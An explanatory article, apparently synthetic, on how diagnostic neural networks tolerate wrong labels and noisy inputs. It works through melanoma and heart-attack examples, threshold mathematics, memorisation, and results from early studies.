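# How well neural networks for medical diagnosis withstand noisy labels and noisy inputs: the early studies and what they mean for safety

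## Diagnostic networks and the two kinds of noise

A diagnostic neural network is a program that takes in data about a patient, such as a photograph, a heart trace or a list of symptoms, and returns a number for how strongly those data point to a disease. The program learns how to calculate that number from past cases that already have a diagnosis, rather than from rules written by hand. The diagnosis attached to each case is called its label.

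Errors enter a diagnostic network through its labels and its inputs. Label noise means that some labels differ from the patient's true condition, so the network learns partly from mistakes. Input noise means errors in the data that the network reads about a patient, such as blur, a wrong measurement or a missing value, and it can mislead even a network that learned from perfect labels. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a review of 60 papers from 2016 to 2023, makes the same distinction but calls input noise "feature" noise. Both kinds matter for safety because a network misled by noise can miss a cancer, which then goes untreated. A hospital may also have only noisy cases on which to test a network before using it.

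### How a network reaches a diagnosis

A simple network for sorting skin lesions into melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and harmless moles (nevi) might have two inputs, the lesion's diameter in millimetres and its number of colours. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum *r* into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−r)). Suppose the constant is −6 and the weights are 0.5 for diameter and 1 for colours. A lesion 8 mm wide with three colours then gives *r* = −6 + 4 + 3 = 1, and a score of 0.73. A lesion 4 mm wide with one colour gives *r* = −3, and a score of 0.05. If the network answers "melanoma" when the score reaches a threshold of 0.5, it classifies the first lesion as melanoma and the second as a mole.

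Dybowski and Gant, in *Clinical Applications of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a network with a single layer of weights, trained with a standard error function, is identical to logistic regression, an established statistical method, and that it can only divide cases with a flat boundary. Real networks add hidden layers between input and output. Each hidden node forms its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curve, and the output node then weighs the results. In principle, two layers of weights are enough to approximate any continuous function. In an image network, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and there can be millions of weights.

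Training sets the weights. The training program computes a score for a labelled case, measures the gap between the score and the label (1 for melanoma, 0 for mole), and shifts every weight a little to narrow the gap. The back-propagation algorithm works out those shifts, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. The program repeats this over all the cases many times.

No step in this procedure checks the label. If a melanoma is labelled "mole", training pushes the weights towards a low score for it, and a network with enough weights can reproduce the wrong label. Such memorisation means fitting individual training labels, including wrong ones, instead of the pattern behind them. It tends to come late, after the network has learned general patterns. De Vos, Jansen and Išgum (2023), in *Stochastic co-teaching for training neural networks with unknown levels of label noise*,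 describe a family of remedies that rely on this order.

### Measuring right and wrong answers

Counting a network's errors requires a more accurate source of diagnoses than the network itself. The reference standard is the best available method of establishing the true diagnosis. For melanoma, it is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. In a clean test set, the labels are uncorrupted and have been checked against such a standard.

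The counts below come from *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, a 2020 study. About 21 dermatologists judged each of 804 images of lesions with known biopsy results, and their majority vote decided each image's label.

| | Biopsy: melanoma | Biopsy: mole |
|---|---|---|
| Vote: melanoma | 261 | 136 |
| Vote: mole | 141 | 266 |
| Total | 402 | 402 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test classifies as sick, here 261 of 402, or 64.9%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it classifies as healthy, here 266 of 402, or 66.2%. Neither figure depends on how common the disease is, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Half of these lesions were melanomas, so 261 of the 397 melanoma votes were correct. If only one lesion in a hundred were a melanoma, the same rates would produce about 65 correct alarms and 3,350 false ones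 in every 10,000 lesions.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging*, a systematic review, lists a 2019 melanoma network that reached 74.1% sensitivity at 86.5% specificity, and 87.5% sensitivity at 60% specificity.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three melanomas score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two moles score 0.5 and 0.2. The melanoma scores higher in five of the six melanoma-mole pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. In the same review, a network from 2018 had an AUC of 0.86, and 58 dermatologists averaged 0.79. If noise lowers every score but keeps the order the same, the AUC does not change, but melanomas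 that used to score above a fixed threshold can fall below it and be missed.

### Three patterns of label noise

The same number of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which cases are mislabeled. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (2014), Frénay and Kabán classified label noise by what the probability of an error depends on.

Symmetric label noise gives every case the same probability, η, of being mislabeled. A tired doctor who labels thousands of lesion photographs and occasionally hits the wrong key produces something close to it. In *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022) simulate this fatigue by flipping labels at random.

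Class-dependent label noise has a different rate for each class, such as one for melanomas and another for moles. If a clinic orders a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious and files everything else as a mole, its archive will contain some melanomas labeled "mole" and very few moles labeled "melanoma". Ding and colleagues attribute this pattern to annotators who have an unconscious bias or misunderstand how the instructions define one class.

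With instance-dependent label noise, the rate of wrong labels is a function η(*x*) of the case's data *x*. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight expert pathologists independently review 792 suspected melanomas. The panel reached no majority on 33.0% of invasive melanomas at most 1 mm thick, compared with less than 3.5% of thicker ones. It is reasonable to expect wrong labels to be more common where experts disagree, although disagreement is not the same as error.

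In 2014, Frénay and Kabán thought it unclear which of these patterns was the most realistic. The melanoma figures favour the instance-dependent pattern, at least for that disease, but it is also the hardest to simulate. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) train a network on correctly labelled images and use it to score how plausible each wrong diagnosis is for each remaining image. They then give each image its own flip rate, varying around a chosen average, and draw the false label in proportion to those scores. This is more realistic than flipping labels purely at random, though it reproduces a network's mistakes, which may differ from a doctor's.

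A stated noise rate can differ from the share of labels that are wrong. Ma and colleagues describe symmetric noise as replacing a label with one drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. With two classes, redrawing 20% of the labels makes about 10% of all labels wrong, whereas flipping 20% makes 20% wrong.

### Where wrong labels come from

The person who assigns the label often does not have enough information. A photograph shows the surface of a lesion but not the tissue underneath, which is why the dermatologists in the table above disagreed with the biopsy on 277 of 804 images. Non-experts add further errors. Crowdsourcing works well for everyday pictures, but Wei and colleagues consider it weaker in medicine, where the task requires specialist training. Experts get tired or distracted, and even careful experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings.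 In the studies in that review, such variation ranges from 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and the dataset.

Labels can also be wrong when no doctor has misjudged a patient. Large collections often take their labels from software that searches written reports for disease names, and the software can mistake a phrase such as "no sign of pneumonia" for a diagnosis. Other labels are wrong because they apply to the whole patient rather than to the part shown in the image. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) examines this problem in ODIR-5K, a collection of eye photographs in which a healthy eye can be labelled with a disease that only the other eye has. These labels are unusually easy to correct because the files still contain the clinicians' keywords for each eye. Errors in typing, transmission and storage can also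 damage records, as can removing names and dates for privacy. Frénay and Kabán cite estimates of around five percent for encoding errors in databases generally, but the rate of wrong labels in medical datasets varies much more.

### Errors and borderline cases

All of this assumes that each lesion has one true label. De Vos and colleagues object that many diagnoses lie on a spectrum, so "wrong label" has no precise meaning for cases in the middle.

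The melanoma panel's results give rough numbers for the difference. The panel's verdict contradicted the local pathologist's diagnosis in 118 of the 792 lesions, or 14.9%. The eight experts unanimously gave another diagnosis in only 11 of these, or 1.4% of all lesions. Those 11 are about as close to plain errors as such a study can come. The local diagnoses among them lean towards melanoma, with nine being some form of it, compared with four of the panel's. For 72 lesions, 9.1% of the total, no five of the eight experts agreed. Haggenmüller and colleagues let the most experienced pathologist settle these, and a different arbiter could have chosen different labels.

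The boundary also moves with time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read lesions after 20 years without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the moles originally labeled atypical. The tissue had not changed, so a network trained on the old labels and tested on the new ones would appear to make errors where only the convention had changed.

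More careful labelling removes only the first kind of problem. A network with two possible answers cannot express an intermediate lesion, a limitation that *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* raises about an early melanoma classifier. The second kind also limits how clean a test set can be, because even biopsy, the best standard for melanoma, is read partly by judgement.

### Noise in the patient's data

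As an example of input noise in the toy network, suppose someone measures the 8 mm lesion as 5 mm. The sum falls from 1 to −0.5, the score falls from 0.73 to 0.38, and the answer changes to "mole". An error of 2 mm would have lowered the score to exactly 0.5 and left the answer unchanged. A network's noise tolerance is the largest input noise, of a stated kind, that leaves its correct answer unchanged. For this lesion, and for measurements that are too small, the tolerance is therefore 2 mm. The kind of noise must be stated because a network that tolerates 2 mm of measuring error may tolerate very little blur.

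Input noise is routine in intensive care. Ding and colleagues used 30-second pieces of pulse signals recorded by a light sensor. Their training set had 78,278 pieces from 3,764 patients, and annotators rated 30% of the pieces as bad quality. Poor data can also produce both kinds of noise at once, since a blurred photograph may mislead both the doctor who labels it and the network that learns from it.

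Random noise of this sort differs from an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to the input chosen to cause an error. An attacker with access to the weights can compute how each pixel affects the score and nudge every pixel in the harmful direction. These nudges add up instead of mostly cancelling out as random ones do. In a single-layer network with weights of equal size and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, they move the weighted sum about 224 times as far as random nudges of the same size typically do. Good results under random noise are therefore weak evidence that a network will withstand an attack.

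A network that tolerates random speckle can still fail when the hospital or scanner changes. A new camera may make every image slightly redder, and a new hospital may see older patients with more advanced disease. Nobody chose these changes to make the network fail, but they shift all the cases the same way, so their effects do not average out over many patients.

### From heart attacks to skin images

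The artificial neuron dates from 1943, but training networks with hidden layers became practical only in the mid-1980s, with back-propagation. Medical uses followed within a few years. Baxt (1990), in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, took the records of 356 patients who had come to an emergency department with chest pain, 120 of them with a heart attack, and trained a network on half of each group. On the other half, the network found 92% of the heart attacks and correctly cleared 96% of the other patients. Among patients whose electrocardiogram did not already show the attack, it still found 80% of heart attacks. Baxt (1992), in *Improving the Accuracy of an Artificial Neural Network*, combined two networks, one trained on low-risk patients and one on high-risk patients. The first cleared a patient if its score fell below a threshold, and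 otherwise the second decided. Together they caught 39 of 40 heart attacks and raised 5 false alarms among 306 other patients, while a single network caught the same 39 but raised 19 false alarms. These results are impressive, but the second study included so few heart attacks that one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points. However, Dybowski and Gant describe a large European comparison from 1994 in which traditional methods were the most accurate on all three medical datasets.

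Neural networks took longer to succeed with images. *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, reports that computers had classified skin lesions for some 30 years with limited accuracy before deep networks, which have many hidden layers, improved the results from about 2016. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* describes the landmark 2017 study, in which Esteva and colleagues trained a network first on 1.28 million ordinary pictures and then on 129,450 skin images. The network matched 21 board-certified dermatologists at recognising malignant lesions. It formed its own criteria from the pixels, whereas Baxt's networks worked from a short list of clinical findings, so it is harder to predict how a blurred image or a batch of wrong labels will affect it. Outsiders could not find out by repeating the work because, as *Enhanced classifier training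 to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* notes, neither the training data nor the test data were public.

Some of the newest diagnostic systems run on general language models, including the one described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which asks questions and orders tests step by step. In simulations, it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference works, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%.

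## What mathematics predicts about learning from wrong labels and noisy inputs

A learner with unlimited training cases and enough flexibility to fit any pattern would score each patient by the share of patients with identical data who are labeled "sick". No real network is this good, but the ideal learner is a useful benchmark because any errors it makes come from the labels, and more data of the same kind would not fix them.

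### Symmetric noise and the 50% line

Let *p* be the true probability that a patient with given data is sick, and let η be the rate of symmetric label noise. The patient can get the label "sick" by being sick and escaping a flip, which has probability (1 − η)*p*, or by being healthy and suffering one, which has probability η(1 − *p*). Added together, these give

η + (1 − 2η)*p*.

At *p* = 50% this equals 50%, whatever η is. As long as η is below 50%, the expression also rises with *p*, so it stays on the same side of 50% as *p*. An ideal learner that answers "sick" when its score passes 50% therefore gives the same answers as it would if every label were right. At η = 50% the labels carry no information.

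The scores do change, however. At 20% noise, a patient with a true probability of 90% scores 74%, and one with 10% scores 26%. Doctors often act on risks well below 50%, so these changes can affect treatment. Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy for every lesion with a melanoma risk above 10%. After training on labels with 20% symmetric noise, the ideal learner gives a mole with no risk of melanoma a score of 20%, so the clinic would biopsy every lesion. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the correction. At noise rate η, a threshold *t* on the true probability corresponds to *t* + η(1 − 2*t*) on the noisy score, which raises the clinic's threshold from 10% to 26% and leaves only a 50% threshold unchanged.

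All this assumes that the flips are random. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, contrast random errors with malicious ones, citing a proof by Kearns and Li that no learning method can be relied on to succeed if an adversary can corrupt a share of the training cases as large as the acceptable error rate. When the flips are random, however, many efficient methods can reach any desired accuracy, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). Errors in hospital archives are rarely malicious or purely random, so the accuracy achievable with medical data probably lies between these two extremes.

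### When labels miss more disease than they invent

A clinic that files every unbiopsied lesion as a mole produces class-dependent noise. Let *a* be the share of sick patients who get the label "healthy", and *b* the share of healthy patients who get the label "sick". The same reasoning as before gives the probability of a "sick" label as

*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

If *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, the labels miss 30% of the disease and contain no false alarms, and the formula simplifies to 0.7*p*.

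| True probability of disease | Chance of a "sick" label with 20% symmetric noise | Chance of a "sick" label with 30% of disease missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 56% | 42% |
| 71.4% | 63% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 63% |

The decision point has moved from 50% to about 71%, and extra cases do not move it back. The ideal learner therefore classifies a patient with a 60% probability of disease as healthy, even though that patient is more likely sick than not. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive a general formula for the new decision point, (1/2 − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*.

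The harm depends on how many patients fall between 50% and 71%. Almost none do if the disease has unmistakable signs. With melanoma, more patients probably do, given how often the expert panel described earlier failed to agree.

The noise doesn't change the order of the patients' scores, because the formula is a straight line that rises with *p* as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. The AUC against the true diagnoses therefore stays the same, so a high AUC doesn't show whether the decision point has moved. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) traces the proof of this AUC result to 2015, along with a matching one for the balanced error, the average of the share of sick patients missed and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. The balanced error is lowest when the threshold equals the overall share of sick patients, and the noise shifts that share and the scores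 by the same formula. If 10% of patients are sick and the labels miss 30% of them, 7% of all labels are "sick", and a patient with a true probability of 10% also scores 7%. A threshold set at the share of "sick" labels thus picks out the same patients as the 10% threshold would without noise.

Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can also correct the 50% threshold. In the example, lowering it to 35% on the noisy score is enough. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting errors on "sick" labels more heavily than errors on "healthy" ones during training has the same effect. The ratio here is 65 to 35, because only the "healthy" labels can be wrong. They also propose changing the penalty for each case so that, averaged over the possible flips, it equals the penalty under the true label. On an artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

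Noisy labels alone are not enough to determine *a* and *b*. Suppose 35% of patients with a certain appearance carry the label "sick". Perhaps the labels are perfect and 35% of these patients are sick, or perhaps 50% are sick and the labels miss 30% of them. Both explanations fit the data equally well, however many patients there are. Toner (2025), in *Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, generalizes the argument: when two different truths can produce the same noisy data but call for different answers, any method that does well on one must do badly on the other. Deciding between them requires outside information, such as a sample of cases re-checked by biopsy.

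Angluin and Laird estimate the noise rate from noisy labels alone. However, they assume that the noise is symmetric and that one of the candidate rules is never wrong, so any disagreement between the best rule and the labels must be noise. In diagnosis, a rule that is never wrong may not exist, because two patients with identical photographs can have different diseases.

### What noise costs in extra cases

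Symmetric noise seems harmless, but it makes learning harder when data are limited, as they are for real learners. Angluin and Laird calculate this effect by comparing a rule that is always right with one that errs on a share *d* of patients. The right rule disagrees with the noisy labels only when a label is wrong, so at rate η. The faulty rule disagrees when it errs and the label is correct, or when it is right and the label is wrong, so at rate *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η, which equals η + *d*(1 − 2η).

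With correct labels, a rule that errs on 10% of patients disagrees with 10% of the labels, while the right rule disagrees with none. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the first rule disagrees with 26% of them and the right rule with 20%, so the gap narrows from 10 percentage points to 6. Chance fluctuations in a measured percentage shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many cases. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction η of the labels is flipped, *n* cases are about as informative as *n*(1 − 2η)² cases with correct labels. The factor (1 − 2η)² is 92% at 2% noise, 36% at 20% and only 4% at 40%. An archive of 10,000 patients with 20% of its labels flipped would be about as informative as one of 3,600 patients with correct labels.

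The rule of thumb is too optimistic for clear-cut patients. To recover *p* from noisy labels, one subtracts η from the observed share of "sick" labels and divides by 1 − 2η, which magnifies the chance error. If *q* is the probability of a "sick" label, the variance per case is *q*(1 − *q*)/(1 − 2η)², compared with *p*(1 − *p*) for clean labels. With 20% noise, a noisy case is worth exactly 36% of a clean one at *p* = 50%, but only about 17% at *p* = 10%, where clean labels hardly vary and noise adds a lot of variation. Screening programmes are closer to the second figure because most people screened are healthy.

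A large enough archive can still supply the extra examples needed to learn from noisy labels, which fits the 2017 finding by Rolnick and colleagues that sufficiently large training sets can accommodate a wide range of noise levels, but its size cannot correct a decision point that class-dependent noise has moved.

### Noise that depends on the patient

The reassuring results above assume that the flip rates are the same for every patient, or at least for every patient with the same true diagnosis. Under instance-dependent noise, this assumption fails and the guarantees become much weaker.

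The mildest version is noise that varies from patient to patient but mislabels sick and healthy patients with the same data equally often. Menon and colleagues prove that the 50% line then stays in place, provided the noise rate η is below one half everywhere. At a true probability *p* of 50%, η + (1 − 2η)*p* equals 50% for every value of η, so variation in η doesn't move the line. The ranking of patients can change, however. A patient with a true probability of 80% whose kind of lesion is mislabeled 40% of the time gets a score of 56%, while a patient with a true probability of 70% whose kind is mislabeled 5% of the time gets 68%. The patient at lower risk now ranks higher, and no single new threshold can correct that.

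The ranking of cases is still preserved if the errors are concentrated where the true diagnosis is most uncertain and some further conditions, given by Menon and colleagues, hold. Doctors who err mainly on borderline lesions may come close to this pattern. The ranking can be lost when doctors find a lesion hard to diagnose for reasons unrelated to how uncertain the true diagnosis is, for example because they seldom see that form of the disease.

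If the labels for one kind of patient are wrong more than half the time, the ideal learner learns the wrong answer for those patients. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, which we can treat as a rare form of a disease (10% of cases) and a common form (90%). Everyone in the example is sick. The labels are wrong for 60% of the rare cases and 48% of the common ones, or 49.2% overall, which is still below half. Yet the rule "only the common form is disease" disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, so it fits them better than the correct rule does.

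Much less noise can cause the same failure. If 60% of the labels are still wrong for the rare form but only 2% are wrong for the common one, the overall rate is 7.8%, which many people would accept in a medical dataset. The true rule disagrees with 7.8% of the labels and the wrong rule with 5.8%, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements misdiagnoses every patient with the rare form. An average noise rate is therefore of little use for judging safety unless one also knows which groups of patients the errors affect.

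Toner uses the term "class-preserving" for noise that leaves the most probable diagnosis unchanged for every patient. Among noise types whose rates depend only on the true class, only symmetric noise below a certain rate does this for every possible disease pattern. With ten classes, the limit is 90%, counting only labels that actually change. Other types can be class-preserving too, but only when the correct class is clear enough. Toner reviewed 211 published experiments on noise-resistant training and found only three that broke the condition. Most of the 211 used pictures of everyday objects, digits or clothes, where one answer is nearly always obvious. Toner points out that in diagnosis, symptoms overlap and the probability may be spread over several diseases. The good results in these experiments may therefore depend heavily on the choice of pictures.

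The proofs also assume a learner that can represent any pattern, and simpler models can do far worse. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio in which even symmetric noise reduces a linear classifier trained with a standard kind of objective to roughly random guessing. Frénay and Kabán list further proofs of harm for linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Large networks avoid this limitation, but they are flexible enough to fit the wrong labels too.

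### Memorisation

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training, diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar patient in the archive and copying that patient's label. Suppose that similar patients always have the same disease and that a random 20% of the labels are wrong. When tested on its own archive, the classifier matches every label, because each patient's nearest neighbour is that same patient. It misdiagnoses 20% of new patients, because 20% of the labels it copies are wrong.

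Now let the five nearest neighbours vote. The answer is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or about 6%. With fifteen neighbours, the error falls to about 0.4%. The labels are as bad as before, but averaging cancels most of the mistakes. There is a limit to this, because a wider vote reaches out to less similar patients. If the archive holds only two examples of a rare disease, they lose every vote of five.

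A network with enough weights can behave like either version. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with completely random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce nearly all of them. Because the labels followed no pattern, the networks could only have memorised them. A perfect score on the training cases therefore does not show that a network has learned anything useful. In the same year, Arpit and colleagues showed that networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this result in *Robustness study of noisy annotation in deep learning based medical image segmentation* to explain why moderate noise did little damage in their work. Early in training a network resembles the vote of five or fifteen, and later it moves towards copying single labels.

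Toner shows this drift on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures. With noisy labels and the usual training penalty, accuracy on clean test pictures can rise and then fall as training continues. At 25% symmetric noise, final accuracy with this penalty was up to 20 points lower than without noise, compared with about 3 points lower when the penalty was mean absolute error.

The two penalties differ in how they treat a case when the network gives its label a low score. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log *s*, where *s* is the score that the network gives to the labelled answer. The mean absolute error is 2(1 − *s*). Suppose a clear melanoma is labelled "mole", and the network gives "mole" a score of 1%. In a two-class network with a logistic output, cross-entropy pulls the weighted sum towards the wrong label with a strength of 0.99, and the mean absolute error with a strength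 of about 0.02. The mislabelled case therefore has almost no influence under the mean absolute error. But a correctly labelled melanoma that looks like a mole also has almost no influence, and Toner notes that networks trained with the mean absolute error tend to learn too little from the data.

Label noise may hurt networks because wrong labels distort the goal of training, as they do when class-dependent noise moves the decision point, or because the network memorises a finite set of wrong labels even though the goal is sound. Toner argues that memorisation is the main cause in the standard experiments, where the noise is nearly always class-preserving and so leaves the goal sound. In addition, the rewritten penalty of Natarajan and colleagues has stronger guarantees than a rival correction but usually performs worse in deep networks, because it speeds up memorisation. The argument is convincing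 for everyday pictures, but in a medical archive that misses 30% of a disease's cases and has many borderline patients, both mechanisms probably operate, and preventing memorisation does not correct the shifted decision point.

If networks learn patterns before noise, one remedy is to stop training early. Researchers usually decide when to stop by tracking accuracy on a separate validation set, whose labels need not be clean if the noise is symmetric. A network that is right with probability *A* agrees with noisy labels at rate η + (1 − 2η)*A*, the same straight line as before, so the version that scores best on noisy validation labels is also the most accurate, apart from chance fluctuations. At 20% noise, the single-neighbour classifier would agree with 68% of the noisy labels and the vote of five with about 77%. Both figures are lower than the true accuracies, but their order is correct.

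Toner tested the idea on ten noisy datasets with six penalties each, stopping after ten rounds of training without improvement. In 93% of the combinations, noisy validation labels did as well as clean ones or came within the margin of uncertainty. That margin is fairly wide because each combination was run only three times, and none of the datasets was medical. Early stopping also worked for several kinds of non-symmetric noise, where the theory gives only weak guarantees. Using noisy labels for validation can fail for other learners. When Toner used them to choose the depth of a decision tree, with 42% of labels flipped between particular pairs of classes, the chosen tree was 18 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

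### When an input error flips the answer

Errors in a new patient's data call for a different calculation, because the network's weights are now fixed. Consider a network with a single layer of weights. Its weighted sum *r* decides the answer, with "melanoma" above 0 and "mole" below. The distance of *r* from 0 is the margin. If each input *i* has a random error with standard deviation σ*ᵢ* and its weight is *wᵢ*, and the errors are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of

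*S* = √(*w₁*²σ*₁*² + *w₂*²σ*₂*² + …).

If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that the answer flips is the area under the bell curve more than |*r*|/*S* standard deviations to one side of the mean.

In the toy network from earlier, with weights of 0.5 for diameter and 1 for colours, the larger lesion had *r* = 1. If the diameter has a typical measuring error of 1 mm, *S* is 0.5 and the margin is two standard deviations, so the answer flips in 2.3% of measurements. With a typical error of 2 mm, it flips in 16%, while the answer for the small lesion, with *r* = −3, flips in only 0.13%. If the diameter error is 1 mm and the colour count also has a typical error of about one, again assumed to follow a bell curve, *S* rises to 1.12 and the answer for the larger lesion flips in 19% of measurements. The colour error contributes most of this *S* because the colour count has the larger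 weight.

A more confident score does not by itself make the answer less likely to flip. Doubling both weights and the constant raises *r* from 1 to 2 and the score from 0.73 to 0.88, but it also doubles *S*, so the answer flips exactly as often as before.

Whether the errors are independent matters even more. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 and a typical error of 1, and a patient has a margin of 2. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, so *S* is 1 and the answer flips 2.3% of the time. If all the inputs share the same error, as when a camera is out of adjustment, *S* is 10 and the answer flips 42% of the time. Each input is equally noisy in both cases, so an engineer who checks one input at a time would see no difference.

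In a network with hidden layers, the same calculation works approximately for small errors if each weight is replaced by the local slope of the weighted sum. These slopes differ between patients, so the calculation has to be repeated for each patient. It can fail for large errors.

### Training with noisy inputs

Angluin and Laird leave input noise during training out of their model because an error can make one patient's data look like another's, so the learner sees a different population from the true one. They mention Quinlan's 1986 experiments, in which wrong labels generally did more harm than errors in the inputs, and the harm from a noisy input depended on how important that input was to the true rule.

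Small input errors can even help. Suppose a network predicts a number *y* from one input *x* as *wx*, and training minimises the squared error. Add random noise *e* to the input, with mean zero and variance σ². The average squared error becomes

(*y* − *wx*)² + σ²*w*².

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. The extra term σ²*w*² penalizes large weights, so training settles on a flatter slope. For example, if patients' diameters have a standard deviation of 2 mm and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the best slope is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of what it would be without the noise.

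Bishop extended this to networks with hidden layers in 1995. For small noise, the network's output at *x* + *e* is roughly its output at *x* plus *e* times the local slope. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise again gives the ordinary error plus σ² times the squared slope. Another term involves the curvature of the response, but Bishop showed that it vanishes close to the best solution. Training with a little input noise is therefore nearly the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on steep responses, a technique called Tikhonov regularisation. The penalty also makes memorisation harder, because a network can reproduce one wrong label among many correct neighbours only if its output rises and falls steeply around that patient.

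This is consistent with the flip calculation, where scaling all the weights up or down made no difference, because the gain comes from changing the weights relative to one another. If two instruments measure the same quantity, one with a typical error of 1 and the other of 2, the penalty is smallest when the better instrument gets four times the weight. The network learns to rely more on the less noisy inputs, so *S* shrinks relative to the margin.

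Bishop's result covers small noise of the kind present in training. Adding random speckle to each pixel penalises steep responses to single pixels, but it does little about a blur or a colour shift that changes thousands of pixels together. The penalty also applies to every steep response, including any that the diagnosis needs. If a faint streak a few pixels wide separates an early melanoma from a mole, too much training noise will make the network ignore the streak.

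## Experiments with small networks and other early classifiers, 1990 to 2006

The networks in the earliest experiments on noise had at most a few dozen inputs. Several experiments instead tested decision trees, rule learners or nearest-neighbour classifiers, which also learn from labelled cases. Results from these other classifiers apply to networks only where the harm comes from the data rather than from how a particular learner uses the data.

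### Wrong labels in the training data

Clark (2000), in *Comparing Huber's M-Estimator Function with the Mean Square Error in Backpropagation Networks*, trained small networks to recognise diabetes from eight measurements, and repeated the experiment on heart and cancer data. Clark switched the labels of up to 25% of the training cases from one class to the other, always in the same direction, and left the test labels unchanged. Each experiment ran 11 times. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

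| Training cases mislabelled | Diabetes | Heart | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.8 | 80.9 | 99.3 |
| 5% | 73.9 | 80.7 | 98.8 |
| 10% | 74.0 | 81.0 | 98.0 |
| 15% | 71.4 | 77.2 | 96.3 |
| 20% | 60.6 | 70.0 | 89.0 |
| 25% | 52.1 | 61.5 | 82.2 |

Clark concluded that networks tolerate about 10% wrong labels and then deteriorate sharply. The formula for class-dependent noise explains the shape of the curve. If two classes are equally common and all the errors fall in one of them, mislabelling 10% of all cases means mislabelling 20% of that class. This raises the decision point, the probability above which an ideal learner chooses that class, from 50% to 62.5%. The decision point is 71% when 15% of all cases are mislabelled, 83% at 20%, and 100% at 25%, where even an ideal learner would have no reason to choose that class. The 10% mark is not a general safety limit, because the effect also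 depends on how common the mislabelled class is. If that class made up only a quarter of the cases, the decision point would reach 100% when 12.5% of all labels were wrong.

When Clark spread the wrong labels randomly over the diabetes data, accuracy hardly changed. This is good early evidence that the pattern of label noise can matter more than its amount, although Clark gives no figures for the random case.

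Clark also replaced the usual squared error with a function by the statistician Peter Huber, which limits how much any single case can affect the weights. Average accuracy barely changed. This is unsurprising for one-sided noise, because limiting the influence of individual cases does not undo the shift in the decision point.

In *Class Noise and Supervised Learning in Medical Domains*, Pechenizkiy, Tsymbal and colleagues (2006) flipped labels at random in eight medical datasets of 85 to 692 cases each. They raised the noise from 0 to 20% in steps of two percentage points. At each step they made 30 random splits, training on 70% of the cases and testing on the other 30%, whose labels they left unchanged. They tested nearest neighbours, C4.5 (a standard decision-tree program) and naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent), but no neural networks.

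All three lost accuracy as the noise rose, usually in a straight line. A learner that copies a single label for each prediction would show the same pattern. If there are two classes and it is right for 85% of patients when trained on correct labels, flipping 20% of the labels lowers its accuracy to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15%, or 71%. Flipping 10% lowers it by half as much, to 78%. These datasets were small, so they contained few similar patients whose labels could average out the mistakes.

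None of the three learners tolerated noise best on every dataset. Noise degraded naive Bayes less than nearest neighbours and C4.5 on three of the datasets, including one on weaning patients from breathing machines, but the other two did better on the voice and larynx data. A hospital therefore could not have used these results to choose a noise-tolerant method for a new disease.

### Too many inputs for too few patients

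A classifier trained on few cases can give weight to an irrelevant input that matches the diagnoses by chance. An ideal learner would give that input a weight of zero, so it would do no harm.

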